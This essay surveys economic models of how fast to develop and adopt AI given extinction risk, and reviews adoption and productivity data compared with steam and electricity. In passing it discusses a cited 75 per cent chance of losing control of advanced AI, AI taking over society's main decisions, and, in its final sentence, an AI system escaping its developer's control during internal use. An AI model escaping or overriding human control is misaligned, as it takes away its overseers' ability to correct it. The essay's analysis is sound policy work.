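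Even people who care only about the living may not accept Bostrom's arithmetic. He notes that the risk x could also stand for the share of humanity that dies at the launch. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen by lottery, and give the rest 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 42 years, compared with 40 without it. The launch would pass the test, though most people would call it mass murder. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each person faces the same odds. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that view would lower his cutoffs. Unless someone adds future people separately, the models count only the deaths of people alive at the time of extinction.

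Häggström also objects that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. He thinks that if you asked an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, she would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. Bostrom considers people's love for their relatives, but suggests that it roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents to live. His argument doesn't address the wish for humanity to outlast everyone now alive.

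The surgery comparison is also weak because a heart patient can decline the operation, whereas nobody could decline superintelligence. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper. Patients also usually have other treatments to consider. If ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, found a way to slow ageing, people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom's calculations show this, but his main results assume no such breakthrough. The models also leave out outcomes that could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the system.

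### One planner, many companies

None of these models estimates the chance that AI will kill everyone. The user has to supply it, and a small difference can reverse the answer. With γ = 2 and no gain in life expectancy, Jones's cutoff is 4.9 per cent. Someone who trusts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent would go ahead, but someone who trusts the AI researchers' 5 per cent, which is just above the cutoff, would not.

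The models also assume a single planner who receives all the benefits, bears all the losses and can stop whenever the losses outweigh the gains. But several companies are competing to develop AI. A company that takes an extra risk to get ahead keeps the profit, while its owners and staff bear only a tiny share of the deaths if things go wrong. The risk is therefore an externality, like the carbon dioxide from petrol. Each company can also argue that if it stopped, its rivals would continue and the world would be hardly any safer. Even if every company accepted Jones's cutoff, their combined risk might exceed it. Jones thinks the result without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

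Competition also limits how long the leading company can pause to do extra safety work. Such a pause, which Bostrom considers relatively attractive, needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead, and in many of his scenarios the best pause is longer than that.

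## Economic models: how fast to adopt a technology that may do great harm

In Jones's models, people decide whether to run AI and for how long, but not how widely. Real technologies spread one industry at a time, so people can also choose how fast to adopt them and use early experience to decide how widely. Economists who have modelled that choice disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to adopt slowly.

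### Waiting for news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting a transformative technology slowly at first. In their model, every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production. If it does, every sector that has switched suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

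In this model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. If a disaster were coming, it would probably have happened by now, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming at all. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to 8.4 per cent, and after 40 years to 3.3 per cent.

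A sector should switch once the extra output from a year's use exceeds that year's expected loss, which is:

chance that a disaster is still to come × chance that it would strike this year × chance of getting stuck × cost of being stuck

Suppose the old and new technologies start out equal, but the old one improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. After 30 years the new one produces 1.2 units for each unit from the old one, so a sector gains 0.2 units a year by switching. With a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck, the first three numbers multiply to 0.053 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.13 per cent. If the damage is twice the sector's output, the loss from being stuck for ever is about 136 units in present value, at a discount rate of 4 per cent. The expected loss is then about 0.18 units, so the sector should switch. If the damage is three times its output, the expected loss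 is 0.29 units and it should wait.

The safest sectors therefore adopt the technology first. Adoption speeds up later, because the acceptable damage roughly doubles each time the chance of disaster halves. The table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's formula to their example, in which the possible damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

| Quiet years | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
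|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | All | All |

The danger only partly explains the slow start. The two technologies also begin equally productive, so nobody gains by switching in the first year. A technology that was much better from the beginning should spread sooner.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

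The faster-growing technology in the table starts to spread after about 9 years instead of 18, but takes about 59 years to reach every sector instead of 43. Full adoption takes longer because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's power, just as more capable AI would write more convincing disinformation. With a 4 per cent discount rate, damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year for ever has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, times the first year's damage. At 3.8 per cent growth, the present value is 500 times the first year's damage.

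After 30 years, the sector whose damage would be twice its output gains 0.72 units a year by switching to the faster technology, compared with 0.2 for the slower one. But it would lose about 908 units if it got stuck with the faster technology, compared with 136 for the slower one. The expected loss is 1.2 units, so the sector should wait. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate, because most of the benefits lie in the distant future.

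This result holds only if the damage grows with the technology and exceeds its benefits, and if some users cannot stop using it. If everyone could switch back, each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better. Growth must also stay below the discount rate, or the value of the future becomes infinite, so with a 4 per cent discount rate the model does not work for the 10 per cent growth in Jones's examples.

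The result depends most on the assumption that users are stuck forever. If they could escape after 30 years, the damage would be worth about 29 times the first year's at the faster growth rate and 24 times at the slower one, a small difference. Faster growth would then be a reason to adopt in more sectors in year 30 of the example. The history of lock-in suggests that people eventually leave old technologies, though it can take a very long time.

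Private firms would move too fast even if they understood all this, because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count the square root of the true damage. A firm that could do damage worth four times its output counts only twice its output, so with the slower technology it switches after about 29 years instead of 40. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. Disinformation can be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to adopt AI when it should be among the last.

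A tax on each sector equal to the damage it ignores would correct both mistakes, but governments rarely know enough to set one. A single tax rate for all sectors slows adoption but doesn't correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free to use it.

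### Learning only by using it

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's harms equally fast whether every sector uses it or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use. If AI's problems show up only when people use it, a society that waits to adopt it learns nothing about them in the meantime.

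His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit in each, but may also do damage larger than that benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit is 1, the damage would be 4, and people give the second period 90 per cent of the weight of the first. If nobody could learn anything, people should use AI only when the chance of damage is below 25 per cent.

Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether AI does damage, and that people can then stop. If the chance is 30 per cent, they expect to lose 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). But there is a 70 per cent chance that AI proves safe, which is worth another 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7 × 1), so they should adopt it at once. Gans's reasoning gives a cutoff of (1 + w)b/(d + wb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and w the weight on the second period. Here it is 39 per cent. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator,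 but the sum it is derived from gives a plus.)

If people cannot stop using the technology, they should start with partial use, so they can learn from it without committing the whole economy. The table shows the best level of use in the first period under each assumption. In the lab cases, testing has an even chance of finding the damage if it exists.

| How people learn | 20% chance of damage | 26% chance of damage |
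|---|---|---|
| They don't | Full use | None |
| By using it, and they can stop | Full use | Full use |
| By using it, but they can't stop | 69% | 47% |
| In the lab, and they can stop | Full use | None yet |
| In the lab, but they can't stop | None yet | None yet |

The case for delay is therefore strongest when people can learn about a technology without using it and cannot give it up once they have it. If they can learn only by using it and can stop later, even somewhat pessimistic people should adopt it quickly.

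Gans thinks lab tests work well for things like drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A month-long trial of a social media algorithm might show no harm, even if the algorithm would, over several years, change how a whole country argues. In a second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), he argues that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than banning a technology in advance, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to consider the danger from the start. This works only when the company can afford to pay for the harm.

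### Coal and AI in these models

Neither account of learning fits coal very well. Britain would have learned little about smoke by waiting, because researchers measured its effects by comparing places that burned different amounts of coal, which supports Gans. But Arrhenius did a kind of lab learning when he calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide from physics, decades before anyone could detect it in the weather.

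Both models also assume that the absence of observed harm is evidence of safety, and for carbon dioxide that was wrong. By 1900 people had been burning coal on a large scale for a century without noticing any warming. This was almost no evidence that coal was safe, because the gas was still building up. When harm takes a long time to appear, not having seen any yet is weak evidence of safety, however much people use the technology, and both models would make people too confident.

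AI's uses differ too much for a single pace of adoption to suit them all. When a company tries a chatbot for customer service, it can see most of the chatbot's mistakes and go back to human staff if there are too many, so Gans's argument for moving quickly applies. A developer who publishes a model's files cannot take them back, so the case for testing first is much stronger.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms like lost jobs and misinformation, which societies have dealt with before. To cover extinction, d would have to include the loss of everything people already have. If d were 100 instead of 4, his cutoff would fall from 39 per cent to under 2 per cent. Learning by use would also be impossible, because nobody would survive.

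### Does progress bring the end closer?

Most growth models assume that the future goes on forever, so in them faster progress always brings more good years forward. Toby Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) points out that humanity's future will eventually end, and that the value of faster progress depends on what ends it.

Suppose that welfare rises by 1 each year, from 1 to 10, and then humanity dies out. Total welfare is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. Now suppose that all progress comes a year earlier, so that welfare starts at 2. If the end comes on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, people still get ten years, and the total is 2 + 3 + … + 11 = 65. If the end comes because people invent something fatal after reaching level 10, they invent it a year sooner, and the total is 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 54. The only change in the second case is that people miss the first year, which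 Ord compares to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

Advancing progress gains 10 if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if it isn't, so it is worth doing if the chance of a fixed end date is above 1 in 11. Ord thinks this kind of calculation is a promising way to defend progress. The required chance is low because the extra year at the end is so much better than the year people skip. If welfare levelled off at 2, a fixed end date would have to be more likely than not.

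Ord argues that the historical evidence usually cited for progress cannot settle whether it is good overall. Economic historians can show that coal and steam made life better, but their data on wages and life expectancy do not indicate whether the same progress also brought humanity's end closer. If it did, Ord suggests, people should speed up some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, and perhaps delay others. He does not claim that progress is bad or that stagnation would be better.

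### How faster growth could make us safer

Ord's fatal invention is dangerous no matter how quickly people reach it. Other dangers last as long as people stay at a certain level of technology. For example, the world has had nuclear weapons since 1945, and every year brings another chance that someone will use them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls this kind of danger state risk, and calls the danger from each new discovery transition risk.

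Moving faster can reduce state risk. Suppose that a dangerous period of technological development lasts 100 years and carries a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year. The chance of extinction during that period is about 18 per cent. If people get through it in 50 years at the same annual risk, the chance is under 10 per cent. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because extinction is eventually certain if the annual risk stays at 0.2 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924 again and again. Each decade might be safer than ours, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs every time.

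That argument helps only if a safe period follows the dangerous one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will give up more for safety. At first they adopt dangerous technologies as fast as they can invent them. Later they spend so much on safety that the risk falls even though technology keeps advancing. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

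In their illustration, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today, peaks in about 25 years and then falls towards zero, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If technology suddenly advanced by ten years, the yearly risk would rise by about a fifth, but the chance of long-run survival would also rise, by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. These figures are not a forecast, because they chose the inputs partly to make a clear graph.

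The result rests on four main assumptions.

- Extra consumption must lose value fairly quickly as people grow richer (γ above 1). Otherwise they never spend enough on safety, and catastrophe is certain in the end.
- Safety spending must work well enough that people could keep their present standard of living, put all further gains into safety, and see the risk fall.
- Governments must balance safety against consumption sensibly, though they need not care much about the distant future.
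- The acceleration must speed up safety as well as danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

The last condition matters a great deal for AI, because building more capable models does not by itself speed up the work of parliaments or treaty negotiators.

Transition risk, the risk that comes with each new discovery, also weakens the result. Moving faster leaves the total risk unchanged if each discovery is equally risky at any speed, but raises it if haste makes each one riskier. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, people face four times the risk for half as long, so the total doubles. Safety spending may offset this, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the overall effect ambiguous. In a newer version (2025), they still conclude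 that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

### Will the danger pass?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that a safe period is coming. People who think existential risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology. Since future technology will be even more powerful, he says, the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising.

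He also shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century. If the risk never changes, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk instead falls to 0.1 per cent after two centuries, the same cut is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably die out before it ended.

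Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the Kuznets curve argument, by Aschenbrenner alone, in which the risk came from consumption. He objected that engineered viruses and AI are dangerous because of advances in technology, however much people consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model withstands his criticism, and it does answer this objection, because its risk grows with technology. But Thorstad also argued that safety is a global public good. Each country pays the full cost of its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit, so all of them spend too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their main results that this problem doesn't arise, and they admit that bad enough policy could reverse those results.

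Fossil fuels are useful evidence here. Londoners breathed their own smoke, and as they grew richer they paid to get rid of it, much as the Kuznets curve predicts. The damage from carbon dioxide falls on the whole world, and global emissions have risen by more than half since 1990, even though the world has become far richer. An AI catastrophe would also cross borders, so carbon is the closer precedent. (A company might still take more care with AI than with carbon, because its own staff could be among the dead.)

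Wealth also helps only if people are still able to choose to spend it on safety. They might lose that ability if AI took over society's main decisions first, as in some of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios. Thorstad leaves open the possibility that AI could instead end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

### Facts that would decide between the models

| Question | A reason to go slower | A reason to go faster |
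|---|---|---|
| Can people find the harm without wide use? | Yes, in tests | No, only through use |
| Can users stop? | No, or only after decades | Yes, quickly and cheaply |
| How long after use does harm appear? | Years or decades | Soon |
| Does damage grow with ability? | Yes, faster than the benefits | No, or safeguards improve faster |
| What makes AI dangerous? | Each step to a stronger system | Time spent with systems that people already have |
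| Do governments spend more on safety as countries get richer? | No, they leave it to others | Yes |

Researchers can study most of these already. They can check whether problems found after a model's release had appeared in earlier tests, and measure how long a firm takes to go back to working without AI. They will find it harder to learn whether the danger comes from each new step or from the time spent at each level, because there have been no catastrophes from which to estimate this.

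In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) adds another unknown, which is how much safety research reduces the risk. He models a laboratory going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control, figures he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He asks whether a regulator could cap the monthly risk at about 1 per cent without delaying the laboratory by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

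To stay under the cap, researchers would have to cut the final system's danger by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months with all the laboratory's computing power devoted to safety, so they would need at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep both promises. If it were somewhat more productive than that minimum, the laboratory could work only on safety at first and then develop the system at its usual speed, with every stage delayed by the length of that initial period. By then it would have more chips, so development would need a smaller share of them and leave more for safety. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. But the 2.9-month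 figure is fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how long a halving would take.

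## Adoption and productivity data: does AI spread like steam and electricity?

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans had to assume how fast people would adopt AI and how soon it would bring benefits. Economic historians have measured both for steam and electricity, and each technology took decades to show up in productivity figures. AI chatbots have been widely available only since late 2022, but we already have enough data to see where AI is following the same path as steam and electricity and where it differs.

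### Eighty years for steam, forty for electricity

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated steam's annual contribution to growth in British output per worker. He added the effect of more steam power per worker to the effect of cheaper power.

For the first effect, Crafts multiplied the growth in horsepower per worker by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year and the owners received 2.2 per cent of national income. This effect therefore added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP, which is about 0.05 percentage points a year over forty years. He made similar estimates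 for railways.

| Years | Stationary engines | Railways | Total added to yearly growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to productivity growth during the classic years of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts attributes this to inefficient engines. Early ones burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, and James Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure engines needed only 5, but they did not become practical for textile mills until the 1840s. A Manchester mill paid as much for a horsepower in 1830 as in 1800. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power.

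Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years after Watt's engine. The abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), gives about 100 years. Watt patented his engine in 1769 and steam's contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, so both figures are defensible. But Thomas Newcomen had built a working steam engine by 1712, and counting from then would add 57 years. The delay for AI also depends on the starting date, which could be the first AI programs of the 1950s, the advances in neural networks around 2012, or the release of ChatGPT.

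The spread of electricity is usually dated from 1882, when the first central power stations opened in London and New York. David (1990) examined it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* because economists at the time could not understand why computers had done so little for productivity. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew much faster. David found that the spread of motors could account for roughly half of that acceleration.

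He attributed the delay to factory design. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, which drove the machines through belts. The shaft had to keep turning even if only one machine was in use, and owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them near it. Replacing the engine with a single electric motor changed none of this. With a motor on every machine, owners could put up light single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But an old factory that still made money was not worth knocking down, so many owners waited until they needed a new one.

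Steam was delayed mostly because the engines were poor, and electricity mostly because factories were slow to change. AI is improving much faster than steam engines did, so we can learn little about AI from steam's 80-year delay. Electricity is the better precedent for the claim that organisations will hold AI back, though it is only one case. David (1989), who compared computers with electricity, warned that the comparison would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

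### The productivity J-curve

A useful technology can make productivity appear to fall while firms reorganise around it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, in a 2021 paper of that name. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures around AI, so output drops to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. National statistics mostly leave out what those ten produce, such as new procedures and better-trained staff. The following year all 100 return to their usual jobs and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22 per cent, but part of that rise is the return on the previous year's investment.

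The official productivity figures are therefore too low at first and too high later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that if statisticians had counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent above the official level.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) found a dip of this kind among American manufacturers that adopted AI before ChatGPT existed. Productivity fell at first, and it fell most in older firms. But productivity would also dip at a firm that spent a year on a useless tool, so we can't tell from a dip alone whether a rise will follow. Anyone who cites the J-curve to explain why AI hasn't yet raised profits should give a date by which they expect it to.

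### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) on this history. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as language models; innovation, which turns those methods into products; and adoption, in which people and firms decide to use the products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and they expect the economic effects to take decades even if invention is very fast. They consider electricity a normal technology too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is trivial.

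In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to critics of AI as Normal Technology in their newsletter of the same name. They further divide adoption into individual and institutional adoption. Individuals have to learn to use the tools, which happens slowly but fairly predictably. Institutions may also have to change their structure or the law, which can take much longer. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the last century, although everyone can see the problems this causes. Competition may also cancel out some of the gains, as when both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents and their clients end up no better off.

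News about AI's abilities therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind about Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Some readers began to agree with it after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange, because they had never predicted that models would stop improving. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough would not be evidence against their argument, but data on adoption and output could be.

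According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, their original essay also claimed that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. That looks too strong for programming and mathematics, where models have improved a great deal by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. It may still hold for medicine or management, where mistakes take longer to show.

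*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says this doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. That is logically correct, because how fast a technology spreads is weak evidence of what it will eventually do.

Another critic, Scott Alexander, bases his objection mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, the strongest defenders of the comparison with electricity, think such systems would still run into obstacles outside the laboratory, but they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeats the qualification, calling the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".

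### Who uses AI, and how much

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and over 900 million in February 2026. No earlier general-purpose technology reached so many people in its first few years. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are no use until your friends join, and because it stops before growth slowed. They are right about the chart, but growth later picked up again, and weekly users quadrupled between August 2024 and October 2025.

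Narayanan and Kapoor also say that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that having a tool is different from using it seriously. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for one recipe counts as a weekly user. In July 2025, 700 million users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four a day each. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried them on a given day. Figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that August show that this was the rate among free users, while the rate among Plus subscribers was 7 per cent. Within days of the release of GPT-5, which chose the right model automatically, the rates rose to 7 per cent among free users and 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. OpenAI had removed the need to choose, which shows that changing a product can sometimes overcome what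 looks like slow human habit.

The share of working hours spent using AI is a better measure of adoption than the number of users. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan points out that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who produced those figures, later put the share at 5.7 per cent in August 2025. They rely on workers' own estimates of how long they use AI, which may be wrong.

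The US Census Bureau surveys firms about their use of AI every two weeks. It originally asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from under 4 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. In late 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent. Most of that jump came from the new wording, which allowed a bakery that used a chatbot for its advertising to say yes. The share saying yes to the new question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026).

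Joining the two series in one chart would make adoption appear to nearly double overnight. Separately, they show steady growth, with more than three quarters of firms still not using AI. The survey gives a small shop the same weight as a company with 50,000 staff. Because large companies use AI more, the share of workers whose employers use it is higher than the share of firms that do. The survey also doesn't record how much each firm uses AI.

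The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reported in early 2026 that 80 per cent of firms in a large National Bureau of Economic Research survey had seen no effect on productivity or employment. In a Gallup poll, 38 per cent of employees said their workplace had integrated AI, about the same as three months earlier. Sam Altman called AI's spread "surprisingly slow".

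McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Few companies can isolate AI's effect on their accounts, so executives are mostly guessing. "Any effect" also covers both small savings and large gains, so average gains could have grown while the share stayed the same. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, but that would give it a reason to report a higher figure, not a flat one.

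### More code, few more products

Software is the hardest case for the view that adoption must be slow. Programmers face few regulations, already work on computers, and can often test what a model produces within seconds. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* surveyed more than 300 developers, and most said they had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents. Respondents may be keener on AI than their colleagues, but others have seen the same change. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) calls adoption in the profession "exceptionally rapid".

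The effect on output is less clear. Across three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that those randomly given an early AI assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025. It gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Sixteen people is a small group, and the tools have improved greatly since. Still, their misjudgement is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

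METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the design no longer worked well. Many developers refused to take part or withheld some of their tasks because they did not want to work without AI. The new estimates suggested a modest speed-up but were too uncertain to rule out no speed-up at all, and the withheld tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. Software developers have adopted AI so quickly that researchers now struggle to find a comparison group.

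Faster coding can also leave lasting problems in the code. Hao He and colleagues, in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters wrote far more code at first. That increase faded within a few months, but their code remained more complex and continued to trigger more automatic warnings. Part of the early increase may have had another cause, because the projects chose when to adopt Cursor, and a team may pick up a new tool just as it starts a burst of work.

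*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. At the largest increase in activity, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. None of these counts measures value. A release can be a new product or a corrected typo, downloads can lag behind releases, and a company's internal software may never appear in public data.

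Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". People have to decide what to build, build it, and then get it working for customers and answer for it. AI speeds up the middle step. If building takes 40 per cent of the time on a project (an invented figure) and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project takes 70 per cent as long as before. Even if building took no time at all, the project would still take 60 per cent as long. They argue that better models alone won't remove the other two steps, and that mass layoffs therefore won't follow.

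The limit in this example holds only if AI cannot speed up the other 60 per cent. An agent that could interview customers, propose features and test them would shorten the first step too. Customers may still insist on having a person to blame, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but what people will accept could change.

### Where AI is faster

AI follows the pattern of steam and electricity most closely in its results. Most firms that use AI cannot yet detect an effect on their earnings, and when more work has been done at one stage, the number of finished products has grown much less than proportionally. The historian Lee Vinsel went further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), telling a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

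Access to AI seems to have spread faster than access to electricity did. In 1899, seventeen years after the first power stations, electric motors did less than 5 per cent of the mechanical work in American factories. Less than three years after ChatGPT's release, American workers used generative AI in 5.7 per cent of their working hours. The measures differ, since a motor drives its machine all day while a chatbot may contribute one sentence to an hour's work. But AI needed no new wiring, and when a company improves its model, every customer can use it the same day.

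Steam also raised productivity so slowly that AI could outpace it and still take a long time to transform the economy. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that the time workers say they save could have raised American productivity by up to 1.3 per cent between ChatGPT's release and August 2025. That would be nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, compared with 0.38 for steam and railways in their best two decades. The AI figure is an upper estimate that assumes people turned the saved time into useful work, while Crafts measured gains that had already occurred. Yet if even half of the estimated AI gain is real, AI achieved within three years what took steam more than sixty.

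AI may also need less redesign than electricity did. People had to rearrange factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can learn to use a company's existing software, read its manuals and help write its new procedures. A system that could do a whole job might fit into a firm much as a new employee does. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, since even in software development, where agents are best, releases have grown far less than code. If releases and earnings began to catch up with code within a year or two, the forty-year precedent would look much weaker.

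### Harms that need no wide adoption

Slow adoption would delay many of AI's harms along with its benefits. Job losses, dependence on a few companies and the loss of citizens' bargaining power can all happen only if organisations hand over a great deal of work to AI. If that takes decades, governments will have time to respond, and they can learn from the firms that adopt AI first.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to danger in general, writing that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that there are many bottlenecks before AI's impacts, "both good and bad". He included existential threats among the effects that people predict too soon.

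But bottlenecks in the average firm don't restrain the most determined user. AI has to change how millions of people work to raise a country's productivity, but one group using it to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid might be enough to cause a disaster. If 100 people in the world would try, the risk depends on whether they can get hold of a capable system, not on whether 5 or 95 per cent of hospitals have reorganised around AI. The risk is greater because, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe, new abilities now reach users instantly.

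Attackers face other obstacles. Someone who wants to release a virus still has to grow it, and AI companies can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious accounts. Defenders can use AI too, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on making society more resilient. This is sensible, but resilience has to spread through the same slow institutions, so slow adoption could hold back defence more than attack. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI for its patients may take as long to adopt it for protecting its computers, while a criminal with a laptop can start using it without anyone's approval.

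An AI system could escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company has adopted it, because developers run their newest systems internally before they sell them.

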